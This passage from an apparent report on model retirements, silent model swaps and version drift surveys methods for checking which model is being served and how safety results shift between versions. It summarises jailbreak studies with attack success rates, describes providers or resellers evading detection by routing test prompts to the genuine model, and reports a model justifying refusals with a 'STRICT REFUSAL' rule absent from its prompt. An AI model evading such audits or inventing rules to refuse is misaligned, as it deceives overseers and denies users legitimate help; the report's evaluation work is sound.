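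The regression result is also less certain than it looks. The regression draws on many commits, but all the commits about one retirement share the same notice period, so the number of retirements matters more. Across 13 of them, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, with a *p*-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without the Assistants API, the correlation among the study's other retirements with a known notice period is only about −0.3. Most of the short notices also came from Anthropic and most of the long ones from OpenAI, so differences between the two companies' customers could explain part of the pattern.

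It is still plausible that a year's firm notice would help. Six months looks less promising, since more than half of the migrations were late in every such case. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4, o1 and other models on 23 October 2026, with 184 days' notice, would be a useful further test. It was still pending when Kim collected the data, but four days after the retirement date, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI had gone ahead.

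Developers seem to respond differently when a shutdown date can move. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers made a fairly steady 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July. They did not rush to migrate before either date or after the shutdown. By contrast, in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many migration commits as in a typical week beforehand. Many of them had presumably learned of the retirement when their applications failed.

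### Failures that nobody noticed

Errors from a retired model are usually easy to notice unless the application hides them. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that the two readers examined (8%), error-handling code had hidden the failure by responding to the provider's error message with an apology to the user, an empty result or a switch to a demonstration mode. One dog-breed identification application answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another team found that its AI analysis had been failing in live use for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

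Programmers write such code because users prefer an apology to a crash. But for a safety assurance, a plausible fixed answer is worse than an apology or a crash. If the pharmacy's app marked every question as routine after its triage model was retired, urgent questions would stop reaching a pharmacist. Kim recommends that error-handling code around model calls fail in an obvious way.

### Precautions that did not make migration timely

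Some developers route all their model requests through an abstraction layer, a single piece of code between the application and its model providers. In principle, this lets them change models in one place. Only 3% of the migrations were in projects that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% of migrations in projects without one.

Kim concludes that an abstraction layer at least makes the repair smaller, but the figures don't clearly support this. The median migration added 20 lines of code in projects that already had a layer and 8 in projects without one. Projects with a layer may be larger, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the layer's effect.

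In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, developers migrated late as often on later occasions as on the first, 73% of the time. With so few projects, an improvement or a deterioration of up to 13 percentage points remains possible. Repairs did come sooner on later occasions, at a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45.

An abstraction layer makes a model easier to replace, but developers still need a reminder to replace it. Kim proposes an automatic check that compares the model names in a project's code with the providers' retirement dates and blocks new releases as a date approaches. Providers could also put a warning in each response from a deprecated model, which would reach the people running the application even if the retirement email went to a former contractor. The study reports no trial of either proposal, but both address the apparent problem that people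 don't learn of the retirement in time.

### Replacements with no sign of testing

A safety assurance depends more on what developers do before putting the new model into service than on when they switch. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether what used to work still does). The code changes themselves show somewhat more evidence of testing. Programmers added at least one line that checks or evaluates a result in 11% of cases, and changed a test file in 16% of migrations away from retired models.

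None of these figures measures testing directly. A team might run its usual automated tests without mentioning them, or test the new model by hand. A programmer may also have edited a test file only to replace the old model's name. But even by the highest of the three figures, more than four in five migrations show no sign that anyone tested the replacement.

The repairs were also small in applications that only send prompts to a model, where the median migration changed two files and added six lines. Applications with fine-tuned models needed far more work, with a median of 693 added lines. Only 8% of the commits involved changes to prompts, although a prompt written for one model may work less well with another. About 70% of the migrations that named a new model stayed with the same provider, usually moving to the successor that the provider recommended. Developers may have assumed that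 the successor would behave much like the old model.

Kim does not report whether late migrations involved less testing than early ones, though people might naturally test less when a live service is down and changing one name restores it. In the pharmacy's case, a programmer could restore the assistant within minutes by entering the successor's name, but the safety case would still cite 300 clean answers from the retired model. Unless the chain required a new test before anyone changed that name, nothing would prompt anyone to revise the claim.

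When a provider reroutes requests to a replacement model, developers have nothing to repair and may never make a commit, so a study of commits would miss many of these replacements.

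## Establishing which model is being served

Rerouting and filter changes can go unnoticed, so to know whether an old safety result still applies, an application's owner must first establish which model is answering and whether it is the one that was tested. Providers' documents contain some of this information. For the rest, outsiders can compare a model's answers over time and look for differences too large to be due to chance.

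### The links in a chain of custody

Tracing a published evaluation to the system now being served requires four things. The evaluation report must identify the exact snapshot that was tested. Customers must still be able to request that snapshot by name. Each reply must identify the snapshot that produced it. An outsider must also be able to check that the model that produced a reply is the one evaluated in the report, without taking the provider's word for it.

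Each missing link causes a different problem. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a published refusal rate applies to the pharmacy's assistant. If the report names only a product family, such as "GPT-5", the regulator doesn't know which snapshot to request. If the provider has retired the snapshot, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. If replies don't identify the model that produced them, the regulator might test a replacement by mistake. Without an independent check, the regulator has to assume the provider is honest and its records are correct.

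Abraham and Bucknall searched for these links in public documents and ordinary API replies. In their scorecard, published in August 2026, they assessed nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions, and seven hosting companies on four further questions. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. The table shows the results most relevant to the chain of custody.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
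|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that stays with one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 (in part) |
| Lets an outsider check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

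Most of these companies test their models and publish detailed results, but they mostly leave out the exact name a customer would use to request the tested model.

Anthropic is the partial exception. It says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest values across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest value is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model could do, but those figures don't describe the model customers receive.

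The zero in the last row reflects a strict standard. A customer who trusts Anthropic can match the model name in a reply to the name in the safety report. Abraham and Bucknall still count the chain as broken, because the name in the reply is only the provider's statement, and no public evidence shows that the weights, system prompt and filters match those evaluated. Trusting the provider is reasonable for many customers, but a regulator investigating that provider would need more evidence.

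Chatbots are harder to trace than APIs. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses at a given time. Someone who tests a model in a chat window therefore can't be sure that the result applies to the API, or to the same chatbot a week later.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author then checked whether the cited evidence supported each score. Because the co-author did not score the companies independently, the study can't show how often two raters would agree. The zero is probably reliable, because the researchers deliberately searched for counterexamples. Results such as "five out of nine" are more likely to depend on the rater's judgement.

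A second audit, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached the same conclusion with a different sample. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and found no complete chain of custody. Its standard also required providers to explain which behaviour changes lead them to repeat an evaluation or narrow an earlier safety claim. Both audits cover only public information, so some providers may keep complete records internally.

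The second audit also included four small experiments on live systems. They examined answers that steer users away from a harmful request without refusing it, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one service, and answers to fixed prompts over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. The researchers could not tell what caused the variation, because no public information linked the services to a specific tested version.

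A forum post, *the name is not the model*, describes a similar problem with two routes to a model of the same name. On one route, the model justified about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in its logged prompt, but on the other it never did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have supplied it, and a customer cannot tell which.

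### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for many categories of harmful content. It calls the tested systems `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but API customers request dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the report doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policy also applies to its whole service rather than to a particular version, so an outsider can't establish which rules the tested system was meant to follow.

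OpenAI could fix the first problem by adding one line to the report. Even then, outsiders would soon be unable to repeat the tests, because OpenAI is about to retire the August 2025 snapshot.

The name `deepseek-chat` illustrates alias drift, in which a name stays the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases served under this name in the nineteen months from May 2024. A study that reports only "we tested `deepseek-chat`" could refer to any of the ten. To identify which one, readers need the test date and accurate release notes from DeepSeek.

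### Ways to prove what is running

The hosting company Replicate already offers some of the version tracking that is missing elsewhere. It identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a short string calculated from the model's files. Changing even one character in the files would almost certainly produce a different hash. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator who records a hash can request the same version later. This shows that it is technically feasible to link an evaluation to a fixed version. However, customers must still trust Replicate to run the files that the hash describes.

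Special hardware could reduce this reliance. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can produce signed evidence of which software and weights it has loaded. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this protection slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced about 3% less text per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first word. These slowdowns seem acceptable for a medical application, although larger models may behave differently. The main obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer this protection. They would also have to publish a hash of the model they evaluated so that outsiders could compare it with the signed evidence.

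### Contracts that discourage checking

Outside testing may also breach a provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine companies. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit using their services to develop competing products, in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Cohere also had the highest percentage score on the whole scorecard, so a company can publish a lot and still forbid outside checks.

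The broader clauses probably matter less to a pharmacy that tests its own app than to a research group or a rival company. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing and rules on which changes providers must disclose.

### Comparing a model's answers over time

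Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Send each prompt many times and store the answers as a reference.
3. Send the same prompts again later, with the same settings.
4. Measure how much the new answers differ from the reference.
5. Raise an alarm if chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

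The procedure needs many answers because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Switching off this randomness doesn't make exact comparison possible. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial services that hosted two open models, and asked for the most likely word at every step. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Differences in hardware and software can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

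Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the comparison as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They gave a model 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asked it to continue each one for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They collected about ten continuations per extract from each version. To compare two continuations, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The test statistic combines these similarity scores, written *k*:

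*D* = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the new answers − 2 × average *k* between the two sets

If nothing has changed, answers from different sets resemble one another as much as answers from the same set do, so *D* is close to zero. For example, suppose a model asked to name a colour used to answer "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, and now gives each answer half the time. Two old answers match 68% of the time, two new ones 50%, and an old and a new one 50%. *D* is then 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

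A tester also needs to know how large *D* could become by chance. One method is to mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, many times. The *p*-value is the proportion of these random splits that give a *D* at least as large as the real one. If the tester raises an alarm whenever the *p*-value is below 5%, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm in one test out of twenty. An hourly test would then give more than one false alarm a day, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

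In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included compressing the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. A tester therefore doesn't need to guess exactly what a provider has changed.

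The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The eleven also included Replicate's version of Llama 3 70B. A content hash could show that such a version had stayed the same, but not that it matched Meta's original.

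Each audit cost less than a dollar. However, Meta's published weights gave the researchers an independent reference, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has for those companies' closed models. A customer of a closed model can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. The comparison may show that the model has changed since the customer's tests, but it can't show that the customer was ever served the model in the provider's safety report. The pharmacy chain should therefore collect its reference answers on the day it runs its 300 safety questions, because it can't collect them after the snapshot is retired.

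### What these tests miss

Cai and colleagues found that several obvious checks work badly. Asking a model what it is usually reveals its family and developer at most, and a system prompt can make it give a false identity. Standard exams don't distinguish compressed models well from the originals. On one widely used exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%, and on another the compressed version did better. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise text from compressed models, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

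Gao and colleagues' test detected compression less than 20% of the time when Cai and colleagues applied it to a smaller model. It worked better on larger models, but not if the provider mixed two versions. When a compressed version answered only 20% of the requests, the test did no better than chance. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected an even smaller share, 16% of requests at its worst, although misrouted answers might differ more from normal ones than compressed answers do.

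A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This is a serious worry with resellers, which profit if they substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers and got results that broadly agreed with those of a separate identification method. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

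### Cheaper detectors

Several newer methods look at only the first token of each answer, which makes them cheap enough to run every day or every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities that some services return. These numbers show how likely the model considered each of several possible next tokens. They fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new means:

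*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |old mean − new mean|, summed over the *n* tokens observed

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They measured its success with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The method achieved 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeated exam questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with this method, $332 with the exam questions and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

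They also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. That is roughly one change per service every 14 months. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

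*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It searches for border inputs, prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. With randomness switched off, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input tiny numerical variations make it alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

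Three answers to one border input are weak evidence. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used five prompts with three answers each. The chance that an unchanged model gives three identical answers to all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. In tests on altered open models, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The closest text-only method cost $67 and achieved an AUC of 0.88.

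The researchers then watched 53 live services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger one. The method detected this rerouting from the answers alone.

Another way to identify a model relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages and used each model's answers as its fingerprint. He compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between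 different models.

With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of substitutes. Most alarms could still be false if few services substitute a different model. If 1% do, the test at this setting will correctly flag about 0.9% of all services and wrongly flag about 7.2%. Only about one alarm in nine would be right, so a customer should repeat the test before accusing a service of substitution.

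Services that host the same model can also have different fingerprints. Bruckner compared the same model across hosts 34 times, and in 10 of those comparisons the fingerprints were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. A reference collected from one host is therefore a poor standard for judging another.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, brought this approach to more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They asked five multiple-choice questions of this kind 50 times each, and used a chi-squared test to compare the answers to each question with a stored reference. They then combined the five *p*-values with this formula:

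*T* = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − *p*)]

The formula weights very small *p*-values heavily. If one question has a *p*-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, *T* is about 64, which corresponds to a combined *p*-value of about 0.005. One question that clearly separates two models is therefore enough, even if the others show no difference between them.

| Method | What it needs | Requests per check | Main result | Cost |
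|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | About 250 | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities | 1 per hour | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Text, with randomness off | 15 | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Bruckner, reduced version | Text | 240 | 9.5% equal error rate | A few cents or less |
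| Miao and colleagues | Text | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003–$0.048 per audit |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable. Bruckner, like Miao and colleagues, tried to tell entirely different models apart, which is fairly easy. Chauvin and colleagues tried to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Cost is no longer a reason for the pharmacy to go without a detector, since a daily check would cost about $18 a year even at the highest price that Miao and colleagues report.

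### The loss of temperature settings

Many repeatable tests depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model is supposed to choose the most likely token every time. Two related settings, `top_p` and `top_k`, limit the choice to the more likely tokens.

Customers are losing these controls. Google deprecated all three settings in the Gemini API on 21 July 2026. Anthropic removed them in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions return the same error if a request uses anything but the default values on Claude 4.7 and later models.

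The change most directly affects the border-input method, which Chauvin and colleagues designed for the lowest possible temperature. At higher temperatures, border inputs are easier to find but less sensitive to changes in the model. Customers also lose a way to hold the service constant, because the provider now chooses the sampling settings. If it changes them, customers may see different behaviour that they can neither prevent nor distinguish from the effect of a new model.

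Temperature 0 never guaranteed identical answers. Bruckner found that a model on a single host gave one consistent answer to 90.4% of his prompts at temperature 0, and the figure fell to 84.5% when he combined hosts. Testing safety at temperature 0 was also unrealistic if customers received answers at a higher temperature. If a model gives a harmful answer to some question one time in twenty at its normal temperature, a test at temperature 0 would probably never show it. Ten answers at the normal temperature would include at least one harmful answer about 40% of the time.

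Tests that compare distributions still work because they use the randomness. Gao and colleagues, Bruckner, and Miao and colleagues all sampled at temperature 1, a common default. A tester can leave the temperature unchanged, collect more answers to each prompt and compare how often each answer appears. The pharmacy should likewise ask each of its safety questions several times and record the proportion of harmful answers.

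Hidden reasoning may be a bigger obstacle, because the answer depends on thinking tokens that the customer can't see. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he could not switch off. Chauvin and colleagues could not apply the border-input method to two open models on Amazon's service because the reply hid the reasoning. Miao and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, and their method still told the models apart. But a fingerprint taken this way may miss a change that affects only long reasoning.

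### Whether a detected change matters for safety

A detector that responds to one step of fine-tuning will also respond to many harmless changes. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which probably reflected a superficial change in how the service divides text. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, changing the settings could trigger an alarm even though the model itself had not changed.

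The size of a difference is also an unreliable guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in differences in their accuracy on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.392). They did not test this for safety, but there is little reason to expect a closer relationship, since a model's style can change completely without making it more dangerous, while a change to one sentence about a drug dose can harm someone.

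Testers can get closer to safety by comparing decisions instead of words. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, suggests sorting each response by its outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. The drift between two versions is then the probability that a request gets a different outcome:

*D* = Pr[outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version]

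Suppose the pharmacy's app sent 40 of the 300 test questions to a pharmacist before an update and still sends 40 after it. If six questions moved from the assistant to the pharmacist and six moved the other way, the total is unchanged but *D* is 12/300, or 4%. Staff can read those 12 questions and decide whether the new choices are better or worse. *RADE* acknowledges that *D* doesn't detect changes within an answer. If the assistant answers a question both times but gives the wrong dose after the update, the outcome is still "answered" and *D* doesn't change, so the pharmacy would also have to check the content of the answers.

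### Whether an undetected change matters

A detector that reports no change is even harder to interpret. Asking for random numbers can reveal that a provider has replaced a model, but is unlikely to reveal a stricter filter that blocks only questions about overdoses. The fingerprint would stay the same even though the pharmacy's customers would notice the filter immediately. To detect such changes, the pharmacy would have to include some real medical questions in its regular checks and send them through the whole app, including the app's system prompt and filter.

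As with Anthropic's routing fault, a change that affects only a small share of requests is also easy to miss.

A thorough test before an update also cannot replace one afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the same 2026 conference as the second audit, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably predict whether it will remain safe, honest and protective of privacy after an update. Two models could pass the same tests and then behave very differently once their developers train them further.

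## How safety results change between model versions

When the model behind an application changes, the old test results remain useful if the new version behaves much like the previous one or is at least as safe. Several 2026 studies comparing successive versions found limited support for either assumption. New versions often do worse on particular questions even when they improve on average, and some produce harmful answers more often overall.

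### Negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered acceptably but the new version does not. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) credits the formal definition to *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024), which also proposed a way to train new versions with fewer negative flips.

Suppose the pharmacy's staff test both versions on the same 300 questions and check whether each answer includes every warning the customer needs. The old version passes on 270 questions and the new one on 279.

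| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 258 | 12 | 270 |
| Old version fails | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 279 | 21 | 300 |

The pass rate has risen from 90% to 93%, but 12 answers that used to include the right warnings no longer do. The average hides them because it reflects only the difference between gains and losses:

change in passes = positive flips − negative flips = 21 − 12 = 9

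Nine gains and no losses would produce the same average, and so would 30 gains and 21 losses. If the 12 lost answers are about doses for children, the staff might reasonably reject the new version despite its better score.

A new version that scores very well can have few negative flips, because each one is a failure by that version. If the old version passed every question, as the pharmacy's assistant did in the original test for harmful answers, any failure by the new version is a negative flip and lowers the total score. Hidden losses are therefore a bigger problem in tests that models partly fail.

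Counting flips from a single run is also unreliable. If both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time, one run of each will show a negative flip 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), even though accuracy on that question hasn't changed.

### Three GPT upgrades, question by question

Xu and Wu dealt with this randomness by asking every question 50 times. In July and August 2026 they gave 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these questions, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 were hard mathematics problems and 300 tested whether a model could follow exact instructions. To switch models, Xu and Wu changed only the model's name, as a customer might when replacing a retired model. They compared the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, because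 a customer can skip a version.

A question counted as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions at once. For example, a question would count as reliably worse if the old model answered it correctly 45 times out of 50 and the new model only 20 times.

To see how often changes would meet these criteria by chance alone, Xu and Wu shuffled each question's answers between the two versions 1,000 times. They found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

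| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
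| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, the newer model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. The 8.3% was on the instruction tasks in the move to GPT-5.5, where the average rose by only 1.9 points. Even the largest average rise, 7.3 points in mathematics, came with reliable losses on 6% of the problems.

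Some changes were temporary. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23% of the problems between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 24% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 15% differed between the first model and the last. A customer who skips a version therefore can't work out the effect by adding up the changes from the two separate updates.

An average over many subjects can also hide a drop in one of them. On the 57 medical questions in the knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.1% with GPT-5.5, while accuracy on the whole test rose. Medical accuracy then rose to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few questions, these figures are a poor guide to medicine in general, but they show why the pharmacy shouldn't rely on an overall score.

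Xu and Wu also checked what a customer would have seen by asking each question once. They drew one of each model's 50 answers to each question and looked for flips. The full data contained 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons. In the single answers, 87 of these appeared as losses, 105 as no change and 10 as gains. Only half of the 175 apparent losses in the single answers were reliable losses in the full data.

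Reliable changes would probably be less common in an ordinary application than in this study, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A question that every model always gets right can't show an improvement. They rejected several well-known tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, because too few questions gave mixed results. The study also covers only one provider.

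### When the format changes but the content does not

The instruction tasks have two scoring rules. Under the strict rule, a program checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it. Under the loose rule, the program removes certain superficial formatting before running the same check.

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from formatting, although gains and losses could be offsetting each other in the loose-scoring average.

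Whether formatting matters depends on who or what reads the answer. A pharmacy customer wouldn't mind a warning in bold type, but the triage model's answer goes to a program, which might look for exactly "URGENT" and send everything else to the assistant. If a new version wrapped that word in formatting marks, urgent questions would then go to the assistant instead of a pharmacist. The strict result is therefore the relevant one for the triage model, while the loose result is closer to what the assistant's customers would notice.

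*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10% between the two versions. Xu and Wu describe the paper as early large-scale evidence that the behaviour of commercial GPT models shifts between dated versions.

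Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the newer version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct. They made a related criticism of a test that asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the study's first version every number was prime, so a model that had switched from habitually answering "yes" to habitually answering "no" would appear to have lost its ability.

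The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but not the claim that its behaviour had changed. An application that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken in June, however good the code was.

### What these tests imply for safety

Neither study gives a rate of safety regressions. Xu and Wu tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and the three models refused to answer only ten times in 135,000 responses. A model can get worse at olympiad problems without getting worse at declining dangerous requests. Developers also train and test specifically for safety, so safety regressions could be rarer than those in mathematics or follow a different pattern.

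Individual answers can flip between versions on safety tests too, so a new version can give harmful answers less often overall but still give them to questions that the old version handled well.

However, Xu and Wu's 20-point threshold would be far too large for most safety purposes. Suppose a model gave no harmful answers in 50 attempts at one question, and its successor gave three. By their criteria, the two versions would be practically equivalent on that question, although the new one answered harmfully 6% of the time. Detecting smaller changes takes more runs, as the discussion of testing a replacement model explains.

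### Attack success rates for three Anthropic models

Direct measurements also show safety both improving and worsening between versions. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. Franco used another model to generate jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests. In the part of the study that included all three models, each received 15,652 attempts.

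Five further models then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four agreed that it was. By this standard, 5.76% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The success rate fell by about half with Fable 5, but this improvement did not carry over to the next release.

Despite the overall rise, the success rate of one of the two types of attack fell for requests that threaten child safety, from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. For criminal and economic requests, it rose from 2.9% to 11.3%. The operator of a service used by children and the operator of one that handles payments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

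Part of the difference between models came from how often they responded. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among the attempts that drew a response, the success rates were about 6.3%, 4.9% and 10.7% respectively. Fable 5 still had the lowest rate, but by a smaller margin. Declining to respond protects people from harmful answers, so the original rates aren't misleading as a measure of harm. However, a later version that responds more often may give more harmful answers, even if the share of its responses that are harmful doesn't rise.

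The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness, because Franco used a different attacking model for each. The first attacker was no longer the strongest available when Fable 5.1 came out, and a stronger one would have raised the success rate even against an unchanged model. The improvement on child safety suggests that the new attacker can't be the whole explanation, since a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would largely settle the question, but Franco had not done so.

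The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must call an answer harmful. Opus 4.8 has the higher rate if one or two votes are enough, while Fable 5.1 has the higher rate if three or more are required. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. One judge confirmed 20% of the answers it graded as harmful and another confirmed 66.5%, so replacing an automated grader can also change a safety result.

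### Harm ratings for eight models

Human raters don't remove this problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, February 2026) compared four models with their successors, using 726 prompts that 26 professional testers had written to elicit harmful answers. Half the prompts included images and half were text only. People rated every answer on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", producing 82,256 ratings.

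Attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became more successful, while attacks on Mistral's and Alibaba's became less so. The gap between prompts with and without images also changed. Attacks with images succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o and 27% against GPT-5, while those with text alone fell slightly, from 30% to 26%. (The paper's main text gives lower figures for GPT-4o, but these don't fit the changes it reports.)

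*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, complicates the first paper's findings. It used the same prompts with the four newer models, in English and in Mexican Spanish. The table shows the English results beside those of the first paper.

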